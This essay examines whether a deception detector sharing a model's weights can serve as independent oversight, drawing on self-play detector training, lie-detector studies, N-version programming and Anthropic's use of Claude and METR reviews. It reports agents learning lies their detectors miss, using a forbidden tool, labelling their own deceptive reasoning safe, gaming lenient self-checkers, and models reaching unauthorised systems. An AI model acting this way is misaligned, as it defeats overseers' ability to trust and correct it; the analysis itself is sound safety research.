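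In tests, the Qwen3-8B verifier wrongly rejected 8.8 per cent of valid reports and wrongly approved 1.9 per cent of invalid ones. A wrong rejection turns a score of 1 into −1, an error of 2, so Li and colleagues put the verifier's error at about 0.18, well below the proof's limit of 0.5. But 0.18 is an average, and the proof requires the error to stay within the limit in every possible case. A verifier with a low average error could still approve every lie of one kind, and the agent could learn to tell those lies.

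### Why the detector learns faster

The proof also assumes that the agent adapts to a detector whose reports are already the best possible. If the detector lagged behind the agent, some lies would go unpunished and training would reinforce them. Li and colleagues therefore update the detector repeatedly while the agent stays fixed, then update the agent once against the improved detector. This schedule is possible only if the agent and detector have separate weights.

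The design comes from prover-verifier games, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write either correct or deceptively wrong solutions to maths problems, depending on its role prompt. A separate, smaller model learned in rounds to tell them apart. The smaller model became harder to fool, but the wrong solutions also became harder for people to spot. The maths problems had known answers, whereas e-PoG has to rely on its verifier's judgement.

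### Results on the role-playing task

GPT-5.6-Sol scored the agents' answers for deception. The score combines judgements of whether the agent confessed, said anything false, blamed other causes or made its motive sound innocent. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 80.9 | 69.0 |
| Task reward only | 93.4 | 76.7 | 30.9 |
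| Self-examination | 87.9 | 86.2 | 73.7 |
| Fixed external detector, no verifier | 86.7 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixed detector with verifier | 60.4 | 22.4 | 96.6 |
| Learning detector with verifier (e-PoG) | 6.3 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The detectors in the last three rows all had separate weights, but deception still ranged from 6 to 97 per cent. The fixed external detector, which gave only a yes-or-no verdict, did about as badly as self-examination. The self-examination and e-PoG rows therefore don't establish that a detector needs its own weights.

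The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because their detectors had the same verifier and differed only in whether they kept learning. Li and colleagues found that agents facing a fixed detector at first deceived less, then found lies that the detector missed. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports a similar benefit from continued learning in tasks that don't involve deception. Results on all five of the paper's benchmarks were lower when the verifier was frozen while the generator improved.

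The verifier mattered just as much. In a second task, the agent answers questions by searching the web. It can also use a lookup tool that gives the correct answer, but the instructions forbid this. Agents trained by e-PoG with the full verifier never used the tool. Without the check on quotations, the verifier approved half of the invalid reports, and the agent used the tool 99.9 per cent of the time. When the verifier gave its score without reasoning first, it rejected 87 per cent of valid reports, and the agent again used the tool almost every time. The detector had its own weights and kept learning in all of these runs.

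### What self-examination rewarded

*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the self-examination method. The model writes its reasoning, assesses that reasoning for deception and then answers. It first learns to make these assessments from examples that another model wrote and people corrected. Then, during reinforcement learning, it loses reward whenever it judges its own reasoning deceptive.

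The model can avoid this penalty by reasoning honestly, or by deceiving and calling its reasoning safe. In one of the accountant's answers in Li and colleagues' study, the agent planned in its reasoning to leave out its misconduct, then praised that reasoning for its honesty and labelled it safe. The reward did not correct this, because the model earned nothing for an accurate accusation. Self-examination therefore did not train a detector role, and its failure is weak evidence about a model that earns separate rewards for deceiving and detecting.

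The assessment also appeared in the same response as the reasoning. Khullar and colleagues found GPT-5's ratings of its own patches least accurate in that position. Li and colleagues followed the original method in using a learning rate one-fifth of e-PoG's to preserve the format of the assessments. Deception scores stayed within about five points of the untrained models' scores, so the reinforcement learning may have changed little.

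Ji and colleagues had reported much better results, with 43.8 per cent less deception than ordinary reasoning on their own benchmark. The two studies used different tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the earlier result suggests that self-examination may be able to do better than the role-playing scores.

Self-examination did much better on the search task. The table gives percentages of episodes, and compliant success means a correct answer without the forbidden tool.

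| Training | Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forbidden tool used | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Task reward only | Forbidden tool used | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Self-examination | Forbidden tool used | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-examination | Compliant success | 0.0 | 21.9 | 27.0 |
| e-PoG | Forbidden tool used | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| e-PoG | Compliant success | 38.2 | 46.8 | 47.4 |

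A forbidden tool call is easier to recognise than a softened motive, which may be why self-examination worked here. But Li and colleagues do not say clearly whether these models started from the untrained version, which hardly used the tool, or from the version that used it almost every time. If they started from the untrained version, there was almost no tool use for self-examination to eliminate. Self-examination also failed to stop the two Qwen models from using forbidden tools in the third task, online shopping, where they made about one such call per episode.

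### A smaller and older detector

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from an earlier generation, to oversee the Qwen3-8B agent. The deception rate on the role-playing task was 5.6 per cent, against 7.2 per cent with a Qwen3-8B detector. Compliant success was also almost unchanged, at 47.8 per cent in the search task and 85.2 per cent in the shopping task. The smaller detector caught less deception during training and usually needed more updates, but the agents ended up about equally honest.

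A detector can therefore be weaker than the agent it oversees, at least when it has a good verifier. The smaller detector did not provide all the oversight, because the verifier was still Qwen3-8B, the model the agent started from. In the main Qwen3-8B experiment, the agent, detector and verifier all started from the same weights. Deception scores were low, so this common origin did not prevent success on these tasks, but all three could share blind spots that the tasks did not expose.

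### When a fixed detector produces honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models with a fixed detector. Some models became honest, while others learned to deceive without being detected.

Each of the 65,000 examples contains background notes, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's assistant has notes showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The detector is a simple classifier applied to the original model's activations for an answer. The researchers trained it on a small set of correctly labelled answers, then used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie the detector caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2.

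If the detector catches a share *t* of ordinary lies, telling one earns on average

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

This average reward for lying is less than the 1 for telling the truth whenever *t* is above one-third. Yet a model trained with a detector that caught 57 per cent of lies went on to lie in 93 per cent of its answers. Ordinary lies would have earned it only 0.29 on average, so it must have learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed. The same selection effect operates in self-play.

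Three conditions decided between honesty and undetected deception:

- **How many lies the detector caught.** With a method called GRPO, most answers were deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies. When it caught 95 per cent, only 8 per cent of answers were lies.
- **How far the model could move from its starting point.** Training included a penalty for drifting away from a reference model that was mostly honest. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left about 90 per cent of answers both deceptive and undetected.
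- **How much the model could explore.** GRPO has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score best, so it can discover lies that get past the detector. Another method, DPO, learns from fixed pairs of answers. It kept deception below 25 per cent with detectors of realistic accuracy, and the strength of the penalty made little difference.

Catching more lies also meant more false alarms. The detector caught about 68 per cent of lies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about 91 per cent at 1 per cent, and more than 99 per cent only at rates above 10 per cent. In the main experiments, a simulated expert checked every flagged answer, so false alarms cost money but did not penalise honesty. When Cundy and Gleave removed this check, early results suggested that deception rose again once the detector caught more than 90 per cent of lies. The verifier in e-PoG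 does the same job as the expert.

The study tested one data set and trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. It counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the notes, so a misleading omission could pass as honest. Still, the results show that a detector built on the deceiver's original model can lead to honesty even if the detector stops learning. They also suggest that the fixed detectors in Li and colleagues' study might have done better if they had caught more lies at the start or if a stronger penalty had limited how far the agent could change.

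### Experiments closer to a fair comparison

The best-controlled test of shared weights comes from image generation. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained a model that makes images and also scores how well they match the prompt. They compared scoring with the weights being trained to scoring with a frozen copy of the original weights, and kept the rest of the training the same.

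Whether the judge was frozen or shared weights with the generator, the generator learned to make images that scored well but matched the prompt less closely. Performance on an outside benchmark fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. Most of the drop therefore came from exploiting blind spots that the judge already had. Sharing weights also made the judge worse. Its AUROC on a fixed set of good and bad images fell to 0.63, while the frozen judge's stayed at 0.81. But freezing the judge did not keep it reliable as the generator changed, and its agreement with outside judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

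In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a language model that checked whether its own answers followed instructions. The model began to approve almost everything. The table gives scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions that ordinary software can grade.

| Checker used in training | IFEval score | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.9 | 0 |
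| Shared weights, no safeguards | 55.1 | 400 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 73.8 | 200 |
| Shared weights, with safeguards | 77.0 | 100 |
| Larger outside model | 85.0 | 500 |

The safeguards included training the checker on correctly labelled examples and penalising it for approving parts of failed answers. With these safeguards, the shared checker did better than a frozen copy with its own weights, although the frozen copy had no labelled examples to learn from. The outside model did best, but it was also much more capable.

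In both studies, the model gained reward when its own checker was lenient, whereas self-play penalises a lenient detector. Neither study can show whether that penalty is strong enough to prevent the same drift.

### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test of weight sharing would remove every other difference between self-examination and e-PoG.

| What has to match | Self-examination | e-PoG |
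|---|---|---|
| Reward for detection | None, and reporting deception costs reward | Reward for a supported accusation |
| Verifier | None | Fixed Qwen3-8B |
| Detector's learning | Low learning rate, no separate updates | Repeated updates before each agent update |
| What the detector reads | Its own reasoning, before the answer | The full record |
| Where it gives its verdict | In the response it is judging | In a separate prompt |
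| Earlier training | Examples of self-examination | None for the detector |

The researcher could then compare three versions: one set of weights given two role prompts, one base model with a separate adapter for each role, and two full copies of the model. The adapter version would help distinguish shared blind spots from conflict between the two roles' gradients. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) prevents this conflict by giving an attacker and a defender separate adapters. If detection improved with separate adapters, gradient conflict would be a likely cause of the shared version's weakness. A fourth version, using an unrelated detector that started with the same miss and false-alarm rates as the others, would help show whether a common origin gives the deceiver and detector the same blind spots.

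All the detectors should judge the same lies written by outside authors, and a model unrelated to any of them should score the agents for deception. Retesting the detectors on a fixed set of statements throughout training, as Chen and Pan did with images, would show whether a rising miss rate came from a worse detector or better lies. Each version would also need several training runs, since one run can collapse for reasons unrelated to whether the deceiver and detector share a model.

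The researcher could not give every detector e-PoG's head start, because a fully shared model cannot update its detector while its agent stays fixed. One option is to update both roles together in every version, which makes the comparison fair but removes a part of e-PoG that may be important to its success. The other is to keep the head start in versions where the weights allow it and treat losing it as a disadvantage of sharing weights.

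## Whether a detector with shared weights is independent oversight

People call a detector "independent" because it makes different mistakes from the deceiver, because it reads something the deceiver did not write, or because of who can switch it off. A fair test of weight sharing would address only the first reason, by measuring how often the deceiver and detector make the same mistakes.

### Five senses of independence

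A detector's **errors** are independent if the lies it misses are unrelated to those the deceiver or another detector would miss. Its **evidence** is independent if it includes something the deceiver did not write and cannot alter, such as the result of the Seer's inspection in Werewolf.

**Rewards** are independent if the detector gains nothing when the deceiver succeeds. Villagers meet this condition, but a model rewarded for answers it graded itself does not. A detector has an independent **training history** if it and the deceiver learned from different data and no single update or act of tampering can change both. **Control** is independent if someone other than the deceiver's developer decides what the detector reads and what happens to its findings.

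| | Same weights, two role prompts | One model with an adapter | Two copies trained separately | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Same gaps in knowledge | Same gaps, except where the adapter fills them | Same gaps at first, may diverge later | Often overlap, but usually less |
| Evidence | Depends on what the detector reads | Depends on what the detector reads | Depends on what the detector reads | Depends on what the detector reads |
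| Rewards | Can be opposed, but change the same weights | Detector's reward can change the adapter alone | Can be fully separate | Can be fully separate |
| Training history | Shared throughout | Shared apart from the adapter | Shared until the copies split | Separate, though the data may overlap |
| Control | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The developer or an outsider |

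Whether a detector shares the deceiver's weights largely determines how much training history the two have in common, and it influences whether they make the same errors. It doesn't determine what evidence the detector sees or who controls it. A developer can give a detector with shared weights the company's payment records, or give an unrelated model only the deceiver's own account.

### Separately written programs that failed together

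Software engineers faced a similar problem with N-version programming, in which several people write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. The engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and people have started experimenting with it again now that language models make extra versions cheap to produce.

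*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that programs written independently fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing them with one another. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

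Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those tests. If these two programs had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

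About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these shared faults. Some parts of the problem may have been hard for everyone, or testing may have removed the unusual mistakes and left the common ones, much as self-play removes the lies that a detector catches.

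Knight and Leveson had tested only one small problem, and they concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless. Some of the method's supporters criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue more generally that when software must almost never fail, experiments cannot establish that separate versions fail independently. They add that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

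Programmers at different universities have much less in common than two copies of one model. If even those programmers made the same mistakes, a developer can't assume that a detector with separate weights will make different mistakes from the deceiver.

Disagreement between two programs can still be useful. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. A developer could similarly pause an AI agent whenever two detectors disagree about it, but this would not catch a lie that both detectors miss.

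### When a second observer adds anything

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives an exact condition for when another detector can help. It describes each observer by a partition, which groups together the cases that the observer can't tell apart. The observer therefore has to reach the same verdict on every case in a group.

Suppose Player 2 says, "I am a plain villager, and I suspect Player 4." The table lists four invented possibilities and what three sources of evidence would show in each case.

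| Case | Speech | Voting record | Seer's inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: honest villager | Plausible | Normal | Not a werewolf |
| B: careful werewolf | Plausible | Normal | Werewolf |
| C: werewolf who votes to save a teammate | Plausible | Suspicious | Werewolf |
| D: werewolf whose story breaks the rules | Flawed | Normal | Werewolf |

A detector that reads only the speech can separate D from the rest, so its partition is {A, B, C}, {D}. A detector that reads only the votes has the partition {A, B, D}, {C}. Their combined partition, which Mahran calls the join, is {A, B}, {C}, {D}, so together they can identify C and D but still can't tell A from B. The Seer's inspection adds information because it separates A from B. A second speech detector with the same partition as the first adds nothing, and neither does asking the first one again.

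Two observers can share weights but have different partitions. Mahran lets a researcher treat either the bare model or the whole deployed system, including its prompt and tools, as the observer. If the researcher chooses the whole system, one set of weights can serve as two useful observers, one reading the speech and the other reading the votes in a separate conversation.

Mahran also considers a source that the observed system controls. Suppose an AI agent writes an account of a purchase, while separate software keeps a log of the tools it used. The agent can pass off the real situation *s* as a different one, *s*′, only if

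*s* ≡_U *s*′ and *s* ≢_j *s*′

The first condition means that every source outside the agent's control looks the same in both situations. The second means that the source it controls would normally look different. The agent can therefore lie about why it chose a supplier, which the log doesn't record, but not about whether it used a forbidden tool. This holds only if the overseer compares the agent's account with a log the agent can't disturb.

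Asking the agent to explain itself again in the same text adds no independent check. A confession is likewise not an independent check on a model that has learned to conceal its conduct, though it can be informative when training has made the model's reports honest.

It is less clear whether a deceiver controls a detector that shares its weights. Within one game of Werewolf, Player 2 can influence Player 6 only through what it says and does. But the detector would be closer to a controlled source if training had taught both roles a signal for letting lies pass. Mahran's theory describes fixed observers and doesn't cover this possibility.

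The theory also concerns what observers can distinguish, not how often they judge correctly. For example, the models that judged their own patches leniently could tell good patches from bad ones in a fresh conversation.

### What a clean verdict is worth

Suppose that one case in ten is deceptive and that a detector clears a case. If *m* is its miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, the probability that the case is still deceptive is

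*P* = 0.1*m* / (0.1*m* + 0.9(1 − *f*))

If 100 of 1,000 cases are deceptive, a detector with a miss rate of 20 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent clears 20 deceptive cases and 855 honest ones. A clean verdict therefore lowers the probability of deception from 10 per cent to 2.3 per cent (20/875). If the miss rate is 70 per cent and the false-alarm rate is unchanged, the detector clears 70 deceptive cases, and a clean verdict lowers the probability only to 7.6 per cent (70/925).

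A developer may not know which of these situations applies. The detector might miss 20 per cent of a fixed set of test lies but 70 per cent of the lies told by a deceiver that has trained against it. The developer would then believe that 2.3 per cent of cleared cases were deceptive when the true figure was more than three times as high.

The value of a second clean verdict depends on how the detectors' errors are related. In the next table, each detector misses 20 per cent of deceptive cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones.

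| Relation between the detectors' errors | Probability of deception after two clean verdicts |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 1.4% |
| Verdicts always identical | 2.3% |

The middle row is calculated by using the joint miss formula for deceptive cases and assuming that false alarms on honest cases have the same correlation. If the two detectors always give the same verdict, the second adds no information.

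Accusations lose less of their value than clean verdicts as the miss rate rises. The detector with the 20 per cent miss rate flags 80 deceptive cases and 45 honest ones, so 64 per cent of its accusations are correct. With a 70 per cent miss rate, it flags only 30 deceptive cases, but 40 per cent of its accusations are still correct, four times the starting rate of 10 per cent. Someone can also check an accusation against the record. A detector that shares the deceiver's weights may therefore be worth running for the cases it flags, even if its clean verdicts mean little.

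### How Anthropic uses Claude to check Claude

Anthropic now uses its Claude models to look for misconduct by other Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during security tests that were supposed to be offline. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that there were no incidents that both Claude and the company's staff would overlook.

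An earlier search had found only three of the four incidents because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Anthropic staff discovered the gap while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A detector with different weights would also have missed the fourth incident if it had read the same incomplete set. METR's involvement helped before METR had judged any transcripts, because it gave Anthropic a reason to look at more evidence.

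Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the report's risk assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted what the company knew. Mythos 5 took 24 minutes and began by declaring a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's work. It was also one of the models the report assessed. Mythos 5 had much more independent evidence than a model reading only the draft would, but Anthropic trained it, chose what it could see and published the result. Anthropic has also included a review by Claude in the alignment assessment of one of its system cards, the documents that describe its models.

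The company has relied on Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 for routine monitoring of internal use. One monitor read a quarter of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents, but only a tiny fraction of most other traffic. About 50 cases a week went on to human researchers.

Deceptive cases that no detector checks are also missed. If the detector with the 20 per cent miss rate checks a random half of all cases, its overall miss rate is 60 per cent, and the probability of deception in an unflagged case rises from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. Checking more cases could therefore help more than replacing the detector with an unrelated model.

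### An outside reviewer with the developer's evidence

In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report, working only from the company's internal version (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the researchers made small changes after receiving its comments but did not change their conclusions.

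METR is a separate organisation, but its evidence came from Anthropic, the company it was reviewing. In Mahran's terms, Anthropic controlled the only source. The researchers could look for weaknesses in the report's reasoning, but they had no logs or transcripts to check its facts against.

The review was still critical. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

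Anthropic's veto therefore did not prevent METR from publishing unwelcome findings in this case. But the review's publication doesn't show whether Anthropic would have vetoed a more damaging one, since a company can keep a vetoed review from the public. A developer relying on a deception detector has a similar problem, because it sees only the lies the detector caught.

METR had more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It used a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning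 threshold for automated research.

This arrangement gave METR better evidence but left readers less able to check its reasoning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Because METR disclosed this, readers at least know that part of the argument is missing.

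In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to hold Anthropic to account, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest.

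Gyges wrote in September, before either review came out. The reviews' critical findings count against the idea that METR's ties keep it from criticising Anthropic. They do not weaken the point about authority, since METR could publish its doubts but could not require Anthropic to act on them.

### Should shared weights disqualify a detector?

An auditor with a conflict of interest has to step aside even if nobody has shown that the conflict affected the audit. The same rule would disqualify any detector that shares the deceiver's weights. One flaw in training, or one act of tampering, could both cause a deception and hide it. The developer can't measure how often this happens, because nobody has a list of the undetected lies. Self-play adds to the danger by rewarding lies that the detector misses. It is therefore safer not to assume that the deceiver and detector fail independently. Butler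 and Finelli argue that nobody can take independent errors for granted even in separately written programs.

But a ban on shared weights would still allow many detectors that have the same blind spots as the model they check, since even Knight and Leveson's separate programmers made the same mistakes. It would also exclude detectors that can catch problems an outsider would miss. In Split Personality Training, for example, the reviewer ran on the suspect model's weights and named invented biases that an outside reader could not have identified from the answers.

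A less strict position accepts such a detector as a source of evidence but not as an independent check. An employee can likewise report fraud without being suitable to audit the accounts, because others can check the report. A developer could investigate everything the detector flags as deceptive but give little weight to what it judges honest until someone has measured which lies it misses. The earlier calculation supports treating the two kinds of verdict differently, because even a detector that misses 70 per cent of lies raises flags worth investigating.

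It may be hard to trust a clean verdict the right amount. No study has measured how strongly errors correlate between a deceiver and a detector that share weights, and any measurement would go out of date as the deceiver changed. Staff who want to release a model may also find a clean verdict reassuring even if their own rules require them to disregard it. A poor detector could also produce more false alarms than reviewers have time to check.

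Others may think that evidence and rewards matter more than whether the weights are shared. Zanolini's payment detectors tended to fail together when they read the same source, while having the same weights made almost no difference. In e-PoG, the detector had its own weights, but when the verifier was poor, agents still used the forbidden tool almost every time. A log that the deceiver can't alter limits its lies, whichever model reads the log. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain more from keeping better records and rewarding only the accusations they support than from adding a second model.

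A detector still has to understand the evidence. If a model never learned that the Witch has only one healing potion, a perfect record of two rescues won't help it catch the lie. Zanolini's study also did not include a pair of detectors that shared both weights and evidence, as the deceiver and detector mostly do in Werewolf.

The value of separate weights therefore depends partly on how much of the checking requires judgement. Ordinary software can compare a payment with a vendor record or confirm that a quotation is genuine, and it does not share a language model's blind spots. Deciding whether a villager's suspicion is sincere requires some understanding of people, and a detector that learned from different experience is more useful for that.
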